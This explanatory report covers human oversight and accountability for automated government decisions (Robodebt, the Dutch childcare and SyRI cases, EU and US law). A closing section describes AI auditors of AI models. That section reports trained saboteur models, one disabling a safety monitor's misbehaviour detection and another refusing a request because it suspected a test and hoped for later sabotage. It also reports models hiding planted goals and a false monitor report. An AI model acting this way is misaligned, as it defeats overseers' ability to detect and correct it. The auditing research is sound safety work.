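Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people by their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where they consider it disproportionate.

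High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. *AllotNet* notes that a system a charity uses to assess its own applicants falls into this category only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them, according to The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

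The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since Green reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Article 14 also doesn't say how long a reviewer must have for each case or how many false flags a review must catch. Much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the word "effectively". They could accept a trained reviewer with the power to override, or ask the agency to show how often its reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

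## Reasons, appeals and responsibility for automated findings

Human review usually happens inside the agency that uses the software. If the reviewer upholds a wrongful flag, the person affected needs someone outside the agency who can ask why and correct it. *Accountability* means that someone has to explain a decision to a body, such as a court, parliament or inspector, that can question them about it and impose consequences. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined it in roughly this way in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An agency that publishes its code is transparent, but it is not accountable unless it answers to such a body.

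Suppose a city stops a woman's housing benefit after a company's model gives her a high risk score. Her notice doesn't mention the score, so she can't challenge it. Her caseworker knows the score but not how the model calculated it, and the city's lawyers can't find out because the company treats the model as a trade secret. If a judge still finds a mistake, the company can say that the city chose the threshold, the city can say that a caseworker made the decision, and the caseworker can say that office policy was to follow the score. All three would be partly right, and perhaps none would face consequences.

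*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that government action has to be "scrutable" before anyone can hold an official to account for it. This means that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. The housing case meets neither condition. Australia's Robodebt scheme didn't either, although its calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

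### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to recover welfare payments from people it believed had understated their income. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

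By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. When a total didn't fit what someone had declared, and the person didn't explain the difference, the Department of Human Services spread the total evenly over the period. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, the department added up the year's pay from the relevant employers and multiplied it by the share of the year the person had spent on benefits. The income it assumed for each fortnight was therefore

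assumed income = (annual pay × share of year on benefits) / fortnights on benefits

Suppose Mia earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives benefits for the other 13. Her annual pay is A$20,800. Half of that, divided by 13, is A$800 a fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (these rates are invented for simplicity):

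| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$4,550. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing Mia's bill to A$5,005 even though she had reported every dollar correctly. The average debt in the real scheme was about A$4,070.

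If Mia's employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the department would have spread her pay over only the fortnights she worked, and no debt would have appeared. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year. People like Mia were common. Austaxpolicy reports that about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart, an unemployment benefit, at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, and about 500,000 more joined and 325,000 left during the year.

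For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and welfare records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. Officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient disproved it. This account comes from the overview by a royal commission (a powerful public inquiry), which is reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

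The Robodebt commission described the automation as a rigid "system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so opaque technology doesn't explain the failure. A clerk who followed the same rules would have made the same errors, but probably wouldn't have sent 20,000 letters a week, as the system did.

### How the checks on Robodebt failed

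The people who received the letters could have been the first to catch the mistake. But as UTS (2023), an Australian university, points out, the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so recipients couldn't tell whether a debt was wrong. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their annual income, with no warning that the department would average it and bill them.

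Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts on appeal because an average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have carried more weight. The lower level's decisions weren't published, so other recipients couldn't use them. An appeals system can therefore work well for the people who reach it without fixing a mistake that affects hundreds of thousands.

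The commission found that officials had also hidden the legal problem. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme. Senior officials gave him the 2014 advice with a false explanation of why it no longer applied, and he reported that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

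In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging income was not permissible, but the department that had commissioned the opinion never had it finalised. The government conceded only after two recipients went to the Federal Court. It recalculated the first recipient's debt as nil, which avoided a ruling. In the second case, in November 2019, it accepted a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

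### Who paid for Robodebt

The government refunded the money it had collected under Robodebt and cancelled the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as the explanation. Some people who received Robodebt letters did owe money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from the settlement because their debts rested on payslips and other evidence of their actual earnings.

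The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know of, or be recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of an act and the harm it will cause. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. Close relatives and others can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed.

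According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027; payments for individual assessments should start in mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the letters were sent. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

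Taxpayers will bear that cost, while the consequences for individuals have been much lighter. The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions made to its investigators are not admissible in criminal proceedings. Both findings concern what officials told others about the scheme; designing an unlawful calculation and applying it to 433,000 people doesn't in itself count as corruption.

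The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and open their business rules to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most, because people who had worked casual jobs could have spotted the flaw in averaging income. The law professor Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

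### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefit, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. Families often had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority's algorithm caused only part of the harm, though people often describe the case as an algorithm scandal.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that reviewers received no information about why a score was high. This put them in the same position as the caseworker in the housing example. The Dutch data protection authority judged the use of nationality discriminatory and in 2021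 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful processing of nationality data.

The size of the debts came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, not from the model. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Suppose care cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered 90% of it, or €10,800, and a mother could prove that she had paid €700 of her €1,200 share but not the other €500. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would cover 90% of €11,500, and she would repay €450. The tax authority reclaimed the full €10,800. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to parents whom they accused of intent or gross negligence.

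Officials selected many families without the model. In the best-known case, in 2014, they suspected fraud at a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of around 300 parents who used it before establishing whether each had done anything wrong. Such group investigations relied on suspicion by association.

If the model had been fair but the rule just as harsh, parents who had lost a receipt would still have faced ruin, although fewer of them might have been foreign nationals. Under a proportionate rule, the mother in the example would have owed €450, but the same model would still have subjected foreign nationals to more checks. The model therefore helps to explain which parents were harmed, and the severity of the harm is explained by the law and the officials. It is unclear how many of the victims the model selected.

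A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It criticised the tax authority, ministers, the parliament that had passed the law and the judges who had upheld it. The government resigned the following month, years after parents had first complained. The cabinet as a whole bore this consequence, rather than whoever had put nationality into the model.

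### The court ruling against SyRI

The Netherlands also ran System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined records from different agencies to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including income, property, debts and education. Software replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. If someone matched, officials restored the name, analysed the case and could send a risk report to the agencies involved. The government did not routinely tell people that they were named in a report.

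On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But it held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even though it imposes no penalty, so the state had to balance that intrusion fairly against the public benefit.

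The state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, the court could not check how SyRI worked, and the people affected could not trace how their own data had led to a flag. Agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poor people and migrants. Without the indicators, the judges couldn't tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The law also provided no independent review of each project before it began. The judges concluded that SyRI's safeguards were insufficient, and the government did not appeal.

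The court did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or that it had discriminated against anyone. Its reasoning made the state bear the consequences of secrecy, because the state can't rely on its own assurance that an intrusive system is fair if nobody outside can verify it. The same software might have survived if the law had given judges and inspectors a way to examine it. In Thompson and Carlo's case, by contrast, the English High Court asked whether a published policy limited police discretion.

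### Notice and reasons under US law

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, along with notice of the reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it gave courts three things to weigh when they decide how much process is due:

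- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- what that safeguard would cost the government

Precision directly affects the risk of mistakes. In the earlier example of a million claims, 78% of flags were wrong, so an agency that stopped payments on a flag alone would usually harm someone who had done nothing wrong. Even an expensive hearing would be easy to justify in that case.

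A school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and the scores could contribute to a dismissal. SAS treated the code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score. In 2017 a federal judge decided that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district later settled. The ruling did not force SAS to publish anything, but it suggested that an agency may be unable to use a secret score for decisions as serious as dismissal.

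Due process leaves a large gap in protection against automated oversight, because it applies only when the government takes something from someone. Selection for an audit generally doesn't count as taking something, so a taxpayer can't use due process to find out why an automated score led to their selection.

US administrative law also requires agencies to give reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged many agency decisions on the grounds the agency gave when it made them, so the agency can't defend such a decision later with a better reason. This rule is hard to meet when a decision relied on a score that no official understood. An expert can run tests afterwards to estimate which facts mattered most, but the result may be closer to a reconstruction than to the reason the official acted on.

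Caputo would extend the agency's record with a "Model and System Dossier" that documents each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An agency could then use one evaluation for many decisions. He also warns that piling up procedure can burden agencies. US regulators, for example, took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard and had to process 700,000 comments. A dossier wouldn't explain to Mia why she had received a bill, but it would have shown a judge or a journalist that the department averaged annual pay.

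### Article 22 and its case law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. People subject to such decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A separate directive, with similar but weaker rights, covers most police work.

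In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely closed a gap that the word "solely" seemed to leave. If one company produced a score and a bank used it to make a decision, neither would have made a fully automated decision. The case began when a lender refused a German woman credit and she asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the person could get no proper explanation from either of them, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

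The same reasoning could apply to a welfare office that almost always suspends payments when a contractor's score is high. It is less clear whether it covers a score used only to refer a file to an investigator, because a court would first have to find that an investigation affects people as seriously as a refused loan. The Dutch judges' view of SyRI's risk reports gives some support to such a finding, but they did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

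In February 2025 the court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A complex formula on its own would not meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

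For a risk score, such an explanation could read: "Your score was 0.61 and we check scores above 0.56. With one registered address instead of three, yours would have been 0.49." Someone whose third address is a clerical error would then know what to correct. But the explanation doesn't show whether counting addresses is a good way to find fraud, and the recipient can hardly test that from a single letter.

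The court said that if a company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a judge, who then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. A country can't have a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### The AI Act's duties and their later start

Article 22 mostly helps people who already suspect that software made a decision about them. The EU's AI Act adds duties that don't depend on a complaint. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and test for accuracy. Before public bodies first use such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must also register its use in an EU database, although police entries go into a section that the public can't see. Public bodies must generally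 tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties would address most of the gaps in the housing example. But like Article 14's rules on human oversight, they have been postponed, and won't apply to uses such as benefits and policing until December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. In the meantime, people have to rely on the GDPR, national law and human rights claims like the one against SyRI.

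These duties will largely not apply to tax. Under the Act's recitals, systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Governments use AI for enforcement more widely in tax than in almost any other field, so many of the risk scores used to choose whom to audit will be exempt.

### Whether disclosure helps people evade detection

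The Dutch state had a serious reason for keeping SyRI's model secret, since people who know what triggers a check can avoid it. If a tax office announces that it checks every claim for travel expenses above €5,000, many dishonest taxpayers will claim just under the limit, at €4,990 for example. Honest taxpayers gain little from knowing the limit.

This argument is stronger when people can easily change what the system checks. A claimant can lower a figure on a form, but can't change what an employer has already reported to the tax office. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the threshold of its face-matching system, 0.64, but knowing it doesn't help a wanted man get past the camera. Openness would not have weakened Robodebt, because recipients could not have used the averaging rule to hide income that the tax office already had on record.

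Where secrecy is justified, an agency can keep the details from the public and still show them to someone who can judge them. The Court of Justice chose this solution for trade secrets. The study of racial disparities in IRS audits showed that it can work for enforcement too, since the researchers published their results without the confidential details they had seen. But the public has to trust the inspector. Australia's Ombudsman was responsible for examining Robodebt and wrongly reassured people about it, so an inspector needs the power to demand documents and enough expertise to notice when an explanation makes no sense.

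An agency can also give reasons for a single case without publishing the whole model. If it waits until it has checked the file, the person can no longer use those reasons to hide anything. Tax advisers might collect a few hundred of these explanations and work out the threshold for selection. The agency can limit this risk by changing the threshold from time to time and by auditing some returns at random, which it should do anyway to find out what the model misses.

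Error rates are the safest thing for an agency to publish. Judges, journalists and people under suspicion can learn a great deal from the share of flags that are wrong, and fraudsters can't use it to evade detection. An agency that refuses to publish its error rate is more likely to have never measured it, or to dislike the result, than to fear helping fraudsters.

### Value choices inside the model

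Some critics object to opaque systems because they hide political choices as well as mistakes. The IRS's decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax determined which people it audited, and Amsterdam had to decide which kind of unfairness mattered most. Both decisions are about who should bear the burden of enforcement, although they look technical. If a legislature made them, people could debate them and vote against those responsible, but when they are built into a model, the public may not know that anyone made a choice.

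Programmers can also change policy by accident. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes how programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Each error in effect created a new rule for everyone it applied to, without the public notice or debate that a written rule normally needs.

Defenders of algorithms reply that human discretion is opaque too. A caseworker who distrusts a claimant because of her accent can write "inconsistent statements" in the file, and may sincerely believe it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that bias can be easier to detect in an algorithm, because investigators can change one fact about a person, run the model again and see whether the result changes, which they can't do with a caseworker. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers'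 bias against women and Dutch nationals only because it was measuring a model and decided to measure the caseworkers in the same way.

This reply is partly convincing, but Kleinberg and colleagues make it depend on good records and access to the model, which the Dutch court did not have for SyRI. It also concerns bias in individual decisions more than the choice of what to look for. Testing cannot settle whether a tax office should pursue mistaken credit claims or hidden business income. An official has to defend that choice to a body that knows about it and can reject it. When ministers approved Robodebt in Cabinet, the proposal before them did not mention averaging.

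## AI systems that audit other AI systems

Companies that develop language models have to check them for unwanted behaviour. Like tax offices, they have more material than their staff can read, so they give part of the work to other models. An *auditor model* is an AI system that tests another AI system, the *target model*, for unwanted behaviour. Much of the published evidence on how well this works comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and audits them this way before release.

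### Too many transcripts, too few auditors

The audits mostly look for failures of *alignment*, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. For example, it might agree with a user who is plainly wrong, or delete test files while claiming to tidy up code.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that produced about 2,100 test conversations. A transcript often runs to tens of thousands of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), according to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025). A person needs about an hour to read a transcript of 20,000 tokens, or some 15,000 words, so reading 2,100 of that length would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

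Few people have the skills to audit AI systems, and Anthropic calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts to test an auditing method properly. People also can't repeat a test once they know the answer, whereas researchers can restart a model from the same point as often as they like.

Speed makes AI agents harder to supervise. An agent that makes payments may complete thousands before anyone looks at the first. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervision after the event stops being an effective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously.

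Shark is right in *AI auditing AI* that AI auditors, unlike human ones, don't get tired. He also says that they don't overlook details as humans do, but tests show that they overlook a great deal.

### From a written instruction to a score

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, shows how an automated audit works. People first write a *seed instruction*, which describes in ordinary language the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor model plays a partner in a wealth management firm who asks the target model for investment advice. The client files include a notice that the target will get new instructions the next day to favour risky investments because they earn higher fees. The audit tests whether the target does anything to resist the change.

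The auditor model then invents the details, including the contents of any client file the target tries to open. The two models converse over many turns. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target finish it.

Early versions of the auditor often asked leading questions. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target model that then contacted the police might only have been following that suggestion. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to reduce this, but says the behaviour remains imperfect. It also found that models were not very good at inventing test strategies from scratch, though they could turn one seed instruction into many variants.

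Next, a judge model scores each transcript against written criteria, such as whether the target deceived the user. Petri has 36 criteria by default. The judge copies out the relevant passages before writing its summary, which Anthropic says reduced the number of made-up details.

People then read the transcripts with the highest scores. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 transcripts, of which 10 show a serious problem, and the judge gives a high score to 9 of those and to 5% of the rest. People then have about 109 transcripts to read, of which only 8% show a serious problem. That precision would be alarming in a benefits office, where a false positive can put someone under investigation, but here a false positive only wastes an hour of reading.

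People should also read a random sample of the other transcripts, much as auditors do with payments, in case the judge overlooks a whole type of misconduct. A sample of 50 would probably reveal a type that appears in 5% of the transcripts, but would probably miss a single serious transcript that the judge scored too low.

A model's average score means little by itself, because it depends on how many seed instructions invite the behaviour. Comparing models on the same instructions is more useful. For its first comparison, Anthropic tested 14 target models on 111 seed instructions and used five models as both auditor and judge, since a judge may favour models from its own family.

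Petri is meant for exploring. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related tool that measures how common a known behaviour is. The tool generates many scenarios around that behaviour and counts how often the target scores at least 7 out of 10 for it.

### Hunting for flaws that researchers planted

Researchers train models to have a known flaw so that they can check what an auditor misses. In July 2025, Anthropic had an auditing agent look for the hidden goal of such a model, which had also learned to keep the goal secret. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, often failing because it stuck to an early guess. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

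Anthropic reported on two other agents at the same time. One wrote tests for a given behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each target and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts. Anthropic warns that the earlier agent's 42% result may be too high, because the company developed that agent on the same hidden-goal model it used for the final test.

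In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditors on a wider range of flaws. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained models to show each one using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a more effective or a less effective method. This gave 56 flawed models (14 × 2 × 2).

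The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. It passed if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| What the auditor could use | Runs in which it found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a technique meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
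| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Text completion gives the target the opening of a plain text, outside the usual chat format, and lets it continue. A model may then write things it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. The helper model writes many different openings. Without the helper, text completion was no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

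Extra evidence sometimes made the auditor worse. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target would try to preserve itself. It also misread good evidence. The summaries directly described one target becoming peppier as a conversation went on, but the auditor reported flattery. The technique for making targets more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

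The results also depended heavily on how the researchers made the flawed models. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger method. On the latter, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles the flaws future models might have.

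A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more. But AuditBench counts a run as a success even if nine of the auditor's ten guesses are wrong, so its headline figures give little information about false alarms.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions with no planted flaw. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the sabotage models stopped the crashes by disabling the parts that detected misbehaviour. The team ran its normal automated audit on all five models. Sam Bowman, a researcher who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to identify them.

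Bowman got all five right. The automated audit's summary report and average scores alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had scored most of the incriminating transcripts correctly, but they barely changed the averages. If 2,000 transcripts have an average misconduct score of 0.20, and 20 of them are replaced by transcripts of open sabotage that score 1.0, the average rises only to 0.208. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading high-scoring transcripts himself.

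The harmless versions made the test harder because they behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic releases. The team says the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with a released model. Bowman considered each harmless version more likely innocent than not, but he had noticed some warning signs, including a clearly false report that one gave while acting as a monitor.

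The test was easy in another way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They sometimes wrote openly about their aims.

### What eight out of ten proves

Suppose an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted flaws. Its estimated detection rate is 80%, but a much worse or much better auditor could have got the same result by luck. An auditor that detects only 44% of such flaws would still find 8 or more of 10 about one time in 40, and one that detects just over 97% would find 8 or fewer about as rarely. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 44% to 97%.

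The same calculation gives these intervals for the tests above:

| Result | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Bowman, with the automated audit, caught 3 of 3 saboteurs | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| He wrongly accused 0 of 2 harmless models | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| An imagined auditor finds 80 of 100 flaws | 80% | 71% to 87% |

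There is particularly little evidence on false alarms. In a test of two harmless models, an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four.

Repeating a test on the same models helps less than it seems to. AuditBench ran its auditor 896 times with each tool (16 runs on each of 56 models), but the models covered only 14 behaviours, and the main results use a single underlying model. The runs give a good estimate of how often the auditor finds those 14 behaviours, but a much weaker one of how often it would find others.

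These intervals also rely on the assumption that planted flaws are typical of natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that can be easy to spot, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. Planted flaws could also be harder to find in one respect, because models with natural flaws haven't necessarily been trained not to confess them.

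A failure at Anthropic suggests that natural flaws can be very hard to catch. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the same behaviour. One is a hacking exercise with a deliberate mistake in its set-up, so that the model can't solve it without attacking something it isn't allowed to. These tests should catch the same behaviour if it recurs, but people wrote them after learning what to look for, so they don't show that the audit would catch a different flaw.

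More testing by outsiders would help. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will regard its results as neutral. According to Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. That makes the audits more independent, but the validation figures above still come from Anthropic's staff, its research fellows and their collaborators.

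### Whether judge models agree with people

An audit's results also depend on the judge, the model that scores the transcripts. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank the transcripts, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.

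Correlation does not reveal whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. A judge that gave every transcript two points too many would still rank them correctly and have a correlation of 1, but it would raise every transcript that deserved a 5 or 6 to Bloom's threshold of 7 or above. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores separately. Agreement was best for low and high scores, so human checks are most needed for borderline cases.

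Some judges are also inconsistent. When each judge scored the same transcript five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. A consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time.

To test the whole process, the researchers told models to show ten odd behaviours and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from ordinary ones. It could for nine of the behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much, so the apparent miss was due to an unplanted flaw in that model.

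### Targets that notice the test

Language models can behave better when they detect a test, which makes them look safer in an audit than they are. One of Treutlein's saboteurs refused an unauthorised request, and a judge that saw only the refusal would have given it a good score. But the saboteur's written reasoning showed that it had considered whether the request was a test, and that refusing might earn it more freedom for "actual sabotage" later.

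Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make tests more realistic. People rewrote the seed instructions with more background, and another model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. With that drop, a model that had said so in 30% of conversations would say so in about 16%. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes affect models that notice a test without saying so.

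Making tests more realistic can also make their results harder to interpret. Anthropic made opportunities for misconduct less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with ordinary material, and some target models overlooked them. Those models then scored lower for taking drastic action without being asked, but that doesn't mean they had become safer.

In other work on coding audits, Anthropic measured how often test transcripts passed for real use. Giving the auditor real system instructions, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, though most of the tests were still recognisable.

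### AI researchers that repair the failures

Developers have also begun to automate the work of fixing problems that audits find. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that reduces failures such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested the results on several safety benchmarks at once, and tried again.

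Anthropic measures success as the share of the remaining safety gap that a method closes:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

According to Anthropic, the AI researchers in the study closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The gap is the difference between a model's original score and a perfect score. For example, if a model originally answered honestly in 60% of a benchmark's cases, closing 85% of the gap would raise that to 94%, and closing 20% would raise it to 68%.

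The agents improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten failures. An agent that works to raise a benchmark score may only train the model to pass that benchmark, so Chen and colleagues also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversations with Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements persisted. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers at the start made no difference to how well they did.

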